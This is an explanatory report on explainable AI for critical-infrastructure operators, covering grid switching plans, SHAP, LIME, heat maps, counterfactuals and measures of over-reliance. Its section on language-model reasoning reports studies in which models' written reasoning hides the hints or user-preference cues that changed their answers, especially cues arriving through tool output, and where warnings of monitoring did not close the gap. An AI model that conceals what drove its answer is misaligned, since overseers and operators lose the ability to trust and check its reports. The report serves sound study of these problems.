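# Explainable AI in organisations that run critical infrastructure: how people use explanations

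## What explainable AI is and where critical services use it

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods and displays that tell a person why an AI system produced a given output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems*, a review by Wiggerthale and Reich (2024), describes its aim as letting people understand the reasons behind a prediction. Explanations are needed because many machine-learning models are black boxes, meaning that an engineer can inspect every number inside one and still be unable to say why a particular input led to a particular output. Such models can inform decisions in power grids, hospitals, railways, banks and water works. Researchers have developed many ways to produce explanations but know much less about what professionals do with them.

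*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes one such decision that grid companies make in the evening, using the example of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. An operator uses a model of the network and forecasts of the next day's generation and demand to check whether the grid would stay within its limits if any single element, such as a line, failed. Engineers call this requirement the N-1 rule. If the check shows that losing one line would overload another at noon, the operator can pay power stations to change their output, which is expensive, or change the route the current takes, which costs very little. Lines meet in a substation on metal bars called busbars. Opening the coupler, the switch between two busbars, splits the substation electrically and pushes power onto other lines. Choosing a switching plan is difficult because there are so many possibilities.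 If only ten layouts were available in each hour, there would be 10²⁴ different plans for a day.

Software can search them. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, list four things that an operator wants to keep low:

- the heaviest loading on any line if one element fails
- the largest number of couplers open at once
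- the number of changes of layout during the day
- the hours spent away from the normal layout, in which every coupler is closed

Usually no plan is best on all four measures. A plan drops out if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining plans form the Pareto front, and the operator picks from those.

The AI advice in this case is the shortlist, and the explanation is the comparison of each plan's merits. The explanation is easy to read, partly because the method is optimisation over calculated power flows and uses no model trained on data. But it has gaps. A loading below 100 per cent means that a simplified calculation found no overheating line, and Groeneveld and colleagues warn that this does not show that voltage or stability is acceptable. The comparison also covers only the plans that the search found. When they enumerated every plan within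 fixed limits for one very congested day, they found plans with little switching and no calculated overload that an evolutionary search (one that breeds new plans from good old ones) had missed. An operator using that search could have read a fair comparison of the listed plans without learning that better ones existed.

The operator decides, but people who did not see the screen that evening may ask about the decision later. If a line trips the next day and a town loses power, the shift manager will want to know why the operator chose that plan, and the engineer who maintains the software will want to know whether the forecast or the search was at fault. A regulator may ask for the record, and so may the managers of a factory that lost a day's production.

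### Which services count as critical

The UK's official definition of critical infrastructure appears in *Contact Us* (2025), a page from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical and personnel security. Infrastructure is critical if its loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services, or significant harm to national security or the functioning of the state. The definition includes the essential workers who run a system. For years there were thirteen sectors: energy, water, transport, communications, food, health, finance, government, defence, the emergency services, space, chemicals and civil nuclear sites. In September 2024 the UK government added data centres, the first addition in almost a decade. The NPSA page now lists all fourteen sectors but still gives the total as thirteen.

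The EU AI Act's critical-infrastructure category is narrower than the scope of the EU directive on the resilience of critical entities. The directive covers eleven sectors, which the European Parliament lists as energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Under the Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, the category covers only critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Within those areas it includes only "safety components", such as the European Commission's example of an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, so an AI system used in a power grid can fall outside it. Wiggerthale and Reich therefore overstate the Act's reach when they write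 that it treats all AI in the management and operation of critical infrastructure as high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* also interprets the Commission's draft guidelines as keeping the category narrow. The duties that come with the category start only on 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.

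In this report, "critical infrastructure" has a broad meaning, close to the British list, and includes hospitals and banks. A narrow definition would exclude many of the workplaces where researchers have observed how professionals respond to AI advice.

### Advice and automation

A decision-support tool informs or recommends while a person makes the decision, whereas automation takes the action itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) divides the range between them into three kinds of control. The group that wrote it includes staff of TenneT, the French grid company RTE and the Swiss railway SBB. Under AI-assisted full human control, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest options, and the person carries out every action. The evening switching decision is an example. In joint decision-making,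 both can observe, decide and act, so each has to keep the other informed of what it is doing. Under full AI-based control, the person directs a set of automatic functions and steps in when something breaks.

The same plant can have several of these arrangements at once. Collington, Flynn and colleagues, writing for BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, advise infrastructure companies to set the level of automation for each task and to reconsider it when the plant changes state. For example, a nuclear station that is generating has different needs from one that is shut for maintenance. They also want the company to decide in advance whether the operator has the final say or only supervises the machine's decisions and can intervene. An operator who has to approve an action needs it explained beforehand, whereas a supervisor mostly needs to know when to step in.

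When operators lack time to check a system's recommendations, decision support can become automation without anyone choosing to automate. *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the example of a reactor operator who receives a recommendation and has no time to check the sensor readings behind it. The operator is formally responsible for the decision, but if nobody has time to read the explanation, the system in effect makes the decision. Operators have more time during the evening grid check, where Viebahn and colleagues report that they can wait about an hour for the software's results.

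### How far AI advice has entered operations

Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the deployment of AI decision support in grid control rooms was "still in its infancy", and named TenneT's GridOptions as one of the first such tools in a control room. They describe air traffic management as centred on people, with controllers and planners ultimately responsible for safety. They say railway traffic systems rely heavily on conventional optimisation, while researchers test learning systems in simulation.

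Grid companies' work in 2026 is still partly about finding out what operators would accept. A team from Elia Group, TenneT and a German research centre showed operators a proposed layout, asked whether they would switch to it and, if not, asked why (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026, *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*). The team then turned the objections into rules for the software. In the same year, Groeneveld and colleagues tested their method on real TenneT data but do not report that operators used it. In Germany, the *InnOpTEM* project developed four ways to include switching in managing overloads, one of them based on machine learning. So far, its methods serve mainly as decision support.

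In industrial cyber security, too, Collington and colleagues write that machine learning has begun to appear in commercial tools that protect the computers controlling physical processes, but that caution "currently tends to block its application". The main reason they give is that companies must show that a system is safe before they connect it, and some machine-learning software is hard to predict.

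In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (September 2026) makes the much bolder claim that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where it acts on physical equipment. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for such equipment, and he doesn't say how many adopters there are. He may be right about some of them, since his claim covers factories, batteries and solar farms as well as transmission grids. Nobody quoted here counts deployments across a whole sector, so the share of utilities whose operators work with AI advice in 2026 is uncertain.

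### Who wants an explanation

A much-cited definition of explainable AI begins with the words "Given an audience". Vatn and Grøtan (2025) stress this point in *Cyber resilience as an organizational outcome in the age of AI*, since an explanation that is clear to one group may not explain anything to another. They sort the audiences around an infrastructure company into layers, with examples they call tentative.

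A console operator wants to know whether the advice is safe to act on now, and wants the answer in terms used on the job, which for a power grid means lines, substations and hours. A data scientist wants to know how much weight the model gives to each input, how it might suddenly break down and whether someone could poison its data. The engineer who builds the model into a larger system shares only some of these concerns, and cares more about whether the whole system is reliable for its intended use.

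Managers are responsible for the service. According to Vatn and Grøtan, the company needs assurance that the AI has not disturbed the processes that guard against major accidents, which a diagram of input weights will not provide. A regulator wants something even more general. An auditor arriving months later needs a record of what the system displayed and how the user responded. The person affected, perhaps a patient or someone whose bank has frozen a payment, wants a reason in plain language and some idea of how to challenge the decision.

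These wishes conflict, because detail that helps an engineer find a fault can slow an operator down, and a summary short enough for the console may be useless to an auditor. Vatn and Grøtan add that if a company is careless about explanations, its AI specialists can gain unusual power over everyone else, because only they can say what the model does.

Research has mostly focused on the technical side of explainable AI. Vatn and Grøtan searched three databases for work on explainable AI and cyber resilience, screened 138 hits and kept ten journal articles, most of which treat explanation as a collection of techniques. Their search terms were narrow, so this finding covers only one part of the subject. Wiggerthale and Reich, who looked across critical sectors, criticise many applications for emphasising transparency and usability more than safety.

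### Relying on advice

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice. It is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude, and one can occur without the other. For example, an operator who distrusts a tool may still follow its advice because the shift is short of staff.

Over-reliance means following an AI's advice when the advice is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion too much weight and to look less hard for evidence against it.

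Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. Someone who lacks the time or data to check advice may follow bad advice without being biased. Automation bias also leads people to skip checks. In the grid example, the screen shows that every line on the chosen plan is loaded below 100 per cent, but it doesn't show voltage. An operator who would normally check the voltage doesn't, because the software raised no warning. Under-reliance also costs money, though less noticeably, because the company pays power stations to change their output when a free switching action would have worked.

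An explanation might expose the bad assumption behind a recommendation, or it might make a bad recommendation look well founded. Finding out which happens more often requires evidence as well as reasoning.

### What different studies can show

Opinion surveys record what people think of explanations or would like from them. They are cheap and can reach professionals in many companies. But they don't show whether people use explanations, and someone who asks for an explanation may never open it.

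In a laboratory experiment, the researchers know the right answers, plant some wrong advice and decide at random who gets an explanation. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the explanation caused the difference. The weakness is usually the participants, who are often students or online workers doing an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake.

Simulator studies can still use planted errors and random assignment while professionals do their usual task in a realistic replica of their workplace. These studies tend to be small, and participants know they are in a simulator and may be expecting trouble.

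In field studies, researchers observe people using a system at work. These studies can show whether people open the explanations, when in the shift they do so, and whether they share them with colleagues. They seldom show how explanations affect accuracy, because nobody may ever learn which advice was wrong, and few employers will withhold explanations from half their staff for comparison.

The ranking therefore depends on the question. A well-run simulator study of reasonable size is the strongest evidence on whether an explanation helps a professional reject wrong advice. A laboratory experiment comes next, and an opinion survey counts for very little. A field study is the best evidence on whether people read explanations at all in a normal week. Engineering tests such as that of Groeneveld and colleagues are not ranked, because they measure plans and involve no people.

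Controlled studies inside utilities are few and small because a grid company has a limited number of operators, each network is different, and no one will test operators by giving them wrong switching advice on a live grid. Such studies are easier to run in hospitals. Doctors read many scans of the same kind, and later tests often confirm the diagnosis, so researchers can assemble cases with known answers and include some wrong advice. Security analysts who review alerts and bank staff who review flagged payments also each make many comparable decisions.

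Some of these studies' findings should carry over to control rooms, because in both settings an expert who is short of time uses a tool that is usually right. But a doctor reading a scan usually considers one patient, while a grid operator acts on a shared network, often with colleagues in the same room, and may go years without seeing a truly dangerous case. Radiology results are therefore some evidence of how grid operators would behave, but weaker evidence than a simulator study of grid operators would provide.

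## How explanations are produced and how they can mislead

Most explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate calculation produces them after the model has produced its output. Because of this separation, an explanation can be bad even when the prediction is good, or look sensible when the prediction is bad. A model simple enough to read directly needs no second calculation, but it may be less accurate.

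### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature is one input to a model, such as tomorrow's wind forecast or the state of a line. Feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to a particular output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It needs the model, the case to explain and a set of background cases for comparison. The user usually sees a bar for each feature, and the bar's direction shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

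SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S is any group of features without i, and |S| is the size of that group. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when feature i becomes known too, and the left-hand bracket is a weight. Adding up over every possible S gives the average change across all the orders in which the features could become known.

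Suppose a model estimates the risk that a line will overload tomorrow, using the wind forecast and the news that a neighbouring line is out of service. It gives a risk of 10 per cent with neither fact, 30 per cent with the forecast alone, 20 per cent with the outage alone, and 60 per cent with both. The two facts can arrive in either order, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Points added by the wind forecast | Points added by the outage |
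|---|---|---|
| Wind forecast first | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 30 (from 30 to 60) |
| Outage first | 40 (from 20 to 60) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The shares add up to 50 points, the whole rise from 10 to 60. Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley value is the only division with this property and two others: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's share never shrinks when the model is revised so that the feature matters more.

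Returning the line to service would lower the predicted risk by more than 30 points, although the explanation attributes only 20 points to the outage. An operator could easily misread this and expect the risk to fall only from 60 to 40 per cent. The 30 per cent for the wind forecast alone is an average over background cases, some with the line in service and some with it out. Since the model gives 60 per cent with the line out, it must give less than 30 per cent with the line in. The bars don't show the full reduction because 20 of the 50 points arise only when strong wind and the outage occur together, and the formula splits those 20 equally between them.

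Even the corrected figure describes how the model works, which may differ from how the grid works. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be read as causal effects only under assumptions that users rarely state and that rarely hold. If windy days in the training records were also days when a neighbouring country sent power across the network, the figure may attribute the effect of those imports to the wind forecast.

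The shares also don't show whether the 60 per cent prediction is right, because SHAP divides up the prediction without checking it. If someone forgot to update the outage record and the line is back in service, the chart will look just as tidy.

The choice of background cases can also change the explanation, even when the model and its prediction stay the same. Suppose the company compares tomorrow only with days that were just as windy. The average prediction for those days is already 30 per cent, so the wind forecast is credited with none of the 30-point rise to 60 per cent and the outage with all of it.

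Most models cannot run with a blank input, so the analyst must also choose how to fill in a fact that is being treated as unknown. The usual shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee describe, is to use values from background cases as if the features were independent. Storms bring both wind and outages, so this shortcut makes the model predict for unusual combinations, such as a storm-damaged line on a still day, that may have been rare in its training data. The other approach uses only values that are realistic given the known facts. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches can give different Shapley values unless the features are independent.

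### LIME's local approximation

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the model with a simpler one that is meant to hold only near one case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for example with slightly more wind or a different line out of service, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The user sees the formula's coefficients as bars, much as with SHAP. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the original model f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity.

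The imitation can be poor. If the overload risk jumps once the wind passes a certain speed, a straight line through the jump will be wrong on both sides. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of explanation methods, therefore stresses the need to know how accurately the imitation follows the model around the case in question. Users can't judge that accuracy from the bars alone.

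LIME also depends on random sampling, so two runs on the same case can give different bars. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this by repeatedly explaining a model's income predictions for the same 120 people in US census records. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run than KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also relies on sampling. The ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the test used a single dataset and the two methods had different computing budgets. A company could check its own tool by running the explanation twice on the same case.

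### Heat maps

A heat map is feature attribution for images. The features are pixels or small patches, and the software colours each according to the share of the model's output attributed to it. A radiologist, for example, might see the scan with a red area over part of one lung.

One way to make a heat map is to hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. LIME does this by replacing patches with an average of their surroundings. Another is to compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a reference image, often a blank one, to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its real and reference values.

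The reference image can distort the heat map. If the reference is black, any black pixel in the scan matches it and scores zero, even if the dark area is the abnormality. A heat map also shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. A red area over the lung could mark a tumour, the edge of a rib or a tube that doctors had already inserted because the patient was ill.

Someone can also tamper with an attribution map. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have produced almost arbitrary maps while barely changing the model's prediction. This is a particular worry in network defence, where an attacker has a motive to make an alert look harmless.

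### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have had to be different for the model's output to change. The usual method searches for the smallest change to a case that flips the output. If the grid model raises an alarm at 50 per cent, the screen might show that there would be no alarm if the neighbouring line were back in service. This helps an operator decide what to do more directly than a set of shares does.

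One case often has several counterfactuals, however, and the software may return one that the operator can't act on, such as less wind. The search may also change one input while holding others at values that could never occur with it. Like the Shapley shares, a counterfactual describes the model's behaviour, which may differ from the network's. For example, returning a line to service redirects current across the network, and a model with no inputs for the flows on other lines will miss that effect.

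In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a looser version for a coal-fired power station at Boxberg in Germany. Their model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, here sensor readings from normal operation. When the plant behaves abnormally, the network reproduces the readings badly, and the size of the error is used as the anomaly score. For any sensor, the dashboard plots the actual readings in blue and the network's reproduction in red, as an estimate of what normal readings would have been.

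This is quick because the network has already produced the red line. However, the line doesn't show the smallest change that would silence the alarm. It is also only an estimate of normal running, and because the network calculates it from the abnormal readings, the fault may have shifted it towards them.

The dashboard uses the same errors in two other displays. A ring chart shows how much each sensor contributed to the total error, which is a form of feature attribution that needs neither SHAP nor LIME. The other display relies on a clustering program that groups anomalies with similar patterns of error across sensors. When an operator selects an anomaly, the dashboard highlights earlier ones from the same group. If one of those, from two weeks ago, turned out to be a clogged coal mill, a field operator knows to check for that first.

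Past cases are easy to understand, but similar readings can have different causes. An earlier case is useful only if someone investigated it and recorded what they found, and if the plant has never had a particular fault before, the closest match may be misleading. Dix and colleagues say their clustering needs more analysis. The five operators they interviewed rated the displays highly, the ring chart most of all, but the interviews didn't test whether the displays helped anyone recognise a false alarm.

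### Why methods disagree about the same case

Data scientists often run more than one explanation method on the same prediction and get different explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. One had seen a past bankruptcy appear as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason to approve it in another.

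Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For images, agreement between methods depended heavily on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, ranked single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001, so their heat maps were practically unrelated.

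In one study, people with experience in explainable AI looked at pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A company shouldn't expect a shift operator to resolve conflicts that specialists often can't.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. SHAP compares a case with a background, whereas LIME estimates how the prediction would change if the inputs changed slightly, so both can be correct. In the overload example, the risk might already have levelled off, so that a small change in the wind would make no difference, even though the wind accounts for much of the gap between tomorrow's risk and an average day's. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct until someone has specified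 the comparison, and they want anyone who publishes an attribution to publish the choices behind it. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so a better algorithm won't solve the problem.

Disagreement between explanation methods can still be a useful warning. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool that displays explanations from several methods side by side. Two forms of SHAP and LIME sometimes differed in the direction of a feature's effect as well as its size. This may happen where data are sparse, features interact or the model's behaviour changes abruptly, and analysts then have reason to be careful with the prediction itself. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because methods that rely on the same assumption can make the same errors.

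Changing the model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model that make the same predictions. Their attributions can differ because two models can rely on different inputs to reach the same answer. An infrastructure company that updates its software may therefore get the same advice with different reasons.

Preparing the data differently can have a similar effect. Patel replaced each person's exact age with a single value for their age band before passing it to the same model. Depending on the bands, the predicted income class changed for 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of people. But for 45 to 94 per cent, the class stayed the same while age's SHAP value changed by more than it normally would between runs. The order of the most important features hardly changed, though, so a user who looks only at the top three would rarely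 notice. This makes the problem somewhat less serious for tools that show a short ranking without the numbers.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how right the explanation looks to someone who knows the job. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful because the method may highlight sensible inputs that had little effect on the output. If a model has learned a foolish shortcut, such as treating every alert from one office as harmless, a faithful explanation will look absurd, but it is useful to an engineer because it exposes the shortcut.

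In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) measured how faithful explanations were to the model and how well they agreed with analysts' judgement, using real alerts from the security team of Tallinn University of Technology. They trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones and explained 2,000 of its outputs with four methods. To test faithfulness, they replaced random groups of inputs with neutral values and checked whether the output changed more for groups that the explanation had rated as more important. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match. To test agreement, they asked the university's analysts to name five features they considered decisive, then calculated how many of the five each explanation ranked near the top.

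| Method | Faithfulness | Match with the analysts' features |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between a case and a reference case back through the network, did best on both. SHAP and LIME, the two most familiar methods, did much worse. These results are averages, and quality varied widely between alerts, so an analyst can't infer from them whether a particular explanation is good.

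Kalakoti and colleagues treat the overlap with the analysts' features as validation of the explanations. That goes too far, because matching an expert's view measures plausibility, which coincides with faithfulness only when the model relies on the same features as the expert. This model was more than 99 per cent accurate on its test data and probably did use sensible features, but explanations matter most when a model does not use sensible features.

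The faithfulness score also has a weakness. Replacing inputs with neutral values creates alerts unlike any real ones, so the model's output may change because the alert is unrealistic rather than because the replaced inputs were important. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* finds severe limitations in tests of this kind. The scores do show that the choice of method matters, but they don't establish that DeepLIFT is the best choice for other models.

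### Reasons written by a language model

A large language model can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which are the easiest kind to read and perhaps the hardest to check. The user asks a question, often supplying documents or logs, and gets an answer with an account of how the model reached it. Many recent models also write a long chain of reasoning before the answer.

Some written explanations are produced by fixed rules. The text summary on the Boxberg dashboard, for example, fills in a template, so a score above a set threshold always becomes "very high". An engineer can verify that the words match the numbers. A language model has no such rule, and its text may leave out whatever decided the answer.

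To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

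Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The worst model mentioned the deciding hint 39.7 per cent of the time and the best 89.9 per cent, so even the best left it out about one time in ten. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning chains but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. That gap matters in a control room because a busy operator would probably read only the answer.

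These percentages depend on the scoring method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so it would be unwise to rank models by small differences or to conclude from the higher figures that models improved between 2025 and 2026.

Planting a remark in the user's question is also unlike most professional work, where software would fetch outage records, emails or manuals. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a setup closer to this. They gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, for example that the user was politically conservative. They put identically worded clues either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. When the answer followed the preference, all 15 models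 were less likely to state that they had tailored it if the clue came from the tool. They were also less likely to do so if they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than if a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

The questions were about politics, ethics and similar matters, so the result may not apply to technical advice. If it does, written reasons will be least complete when a model draws on raw logs and documents, which is how an infrastructure company would most likely use it. Another concern is that the reasoning of OpenAI's newest model had become harder to monitor, according to the company's *Safety overview* (September 2026).

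Incomplete reasons can still be useful. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning text can help people detect bad behaviour even when it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. An operator can also check the facts in the text, for example by opening the record of an outage it mentions. This shows whether the stated reason is true, but not whether the model relied on it.

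### Readable models or explanations of opaque ones

Some researchers would rather avoid post hoc explanations in critical infrastructure. Wala (2024), in *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, prefers models that people can read directly. The simplest are if-then rules, such as one that starts a pump when a reservoir falls below a set level, and decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions. A generalised additive model (GAM) is more flexible. It fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a water company could look at the curves for temperature, time of day and past use to see how each affects the demand forecast.

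The great advantage is that the explanation is faithful to the model, because the curve on the screen is part of the calculation. Engineers can also inspect the whole model before anyone uses it and notice, for instance, that forecast demand falls on the hottest days because a sensor used to fail in the heat. Post hoc explanations of single cases might never reveal this problem.

The main objection to simple models is that they can be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee agree that a simple model is its own best explanation, but they developed SHAP because large datasets have increased the benefits of complex models. In the overload example, wind alone adds 20 points to the starting risk and the outage alone adds 10, so a simple model that only added the separate effects would predict 40 per cent when both occur, well below the opaque model's 60 per cent. A designer can add a term for that pair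 of inputs, but each such term makes the model harder to read.

How much accuracy a company would lose by using a readable model depends on the task. Wala cites a study in which Zschech and colleagues compared five kinds of GAM with four opaque methods, and with decision trees and linear regression, on twelve datasets. GAMs performed best on five of the datasets, and the differences in performance were tiny. The team used recommended settings, so careful tuning might have widened the gaps. Wala accepts that readable models generally do worse on very complex tasks. The most likely examples are tasks that involve scans, free text or hundreds of simultaneous sensor signals.

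Readable models also have limits. A decision tree with thousands of branches is too large for anyone to understand, and a curve in a GAM, like a SHAP bar, doesn't prove causation. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people less able to detect and correct the models' mistakes.

Wala's legal argument for readable models is weaker than the technical one. Wala argues that they fit the EU AI Act best, but also cites Panigutti and colleagues, who find that the Act requires neither explainable AI techniques nor models that are transparent by design. A better reason for a company to choose a readable model is that its engineers can check it.

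The case for readable models is strong when forecasts use a modest number of measured quantities. The evidence suggests that these models lose little accuracy, and the company does not have to establish whether each explanation is faithful to the model. It makes sense to build a readable model first and to accept an opaque one only if tests on the company's own data show a gain that matters in operation. Readable models are likely to lose more accuracy on scans, free text and dense sensor data, and companies that use opaque models for such data will have to test the explanations as well as the predictions.

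## How over-reliance is measured, and what laboratory studies find on average

An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping its reader spot bad advice. To test whether it helps, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the advice. An operator who approves a wrong recommendation may have been misled by it, or may have been about to make the same mistake anyway.

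Researchers usually measure over-reliance by asking each participant to decide twice. The participant studies a case and gives an answer, then sees the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and either keeps the answer or changes it. The researchers record whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right. Of the 22 studies measuring appropriate reliance that were reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this design.

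### Two ratios

When the participant and the AI agree from the start, the final answer rarely changes, and nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed counting only the cases in which one of the two was right and the other wrong. Their two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, are:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice
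- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A person who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who always ignores it gets the reverse. To score high on both, a person must tell good advice from bad.

An older method counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was already wrong before seeing the advice. A group that is bad at the task will therefore appear to rely heavily on the AI. Raees and Papangelis found that about ten studies used the older method and about ten used the newer ratios, which makes results hard to compare.

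### A hundred cases

In an invented example, an operator works through 100 yes-or-no cases with plain advice from an AI. A second version of the experiment adds explanations to the advice. Working alone, the AI would get 90 cases right and the operator 80. We assume that the operator never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
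|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Only the AI | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Only the operator | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 89 |

With explanations, RAIR rises from 0.50 (8/16) to 0.88 (14/16), but RSR falls from 0.67 (4/6) to 0.17 (1/6). The explanations have made the operator more willing to follow the AI whether or not it is right. The operator still gets three more cases right overall, because when the two disagree, the AI is right 16 times and the operator only 6.

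Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes in a control room are seldom equally serious. Missing a good switching plan only costs money, whereas abandoning a sound plan for a bad one could overload a line. Suppose each harmful switch to wrong advice counts as ten units of harm and each missed correction counts as one. The comparison can leave out the four cases that nobody gets right, because they are the same in every arrangement.

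| Arrangement | Correct | Harmful switches | Missed corrections | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without AI | 80 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Advice without explanations | 86 | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| Advice with explanations | 89 | 5 | 2 | 52 |
| Always following the AI | 90 | 6 | 0 | 60 |

Adding explanations raises the loss from 28 to 52. The ranking by loss is the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy, and the operator would do least damage with no AI.

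The explanations add three harmful switches and remove six missed corrections, so they do net harm only if a harmful switch is more than twice as bad as a missed correction. If it is more than four times as bad, even advice without explanations does harm. A company that wants to know whether explanations make its service safer therefore needs both ratios and a rough idea of how bad each kind of mistake is.

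Real experiments have produced the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised RAIR by between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent compared with explanations based on features alone. They also lowered RSR by between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation. These ranges are so wide that the study is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

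*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder case, in which written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and by 3.8 points with another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly a third in the odds of overriding wrong advice to a rise of a fifth. The overall rate therefore improved without any sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

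### What trust ratings miss

Many studies also ask participants how far they trust the AI, typically on a five-point scale. These ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI, and so accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation between people. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to score lower on the questionnaire, so a low score may come from a careful user.

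Even a perfect correlation would not solve the problem, because following the AI more often is good only when the AI is right. The agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's, has the same limitation. In the 100 cases above, it rises from 88% to 97% when the company adds explanations. Three of the nine extra agreements are with wrong advice, which a manager could miss by looking only at the rate.

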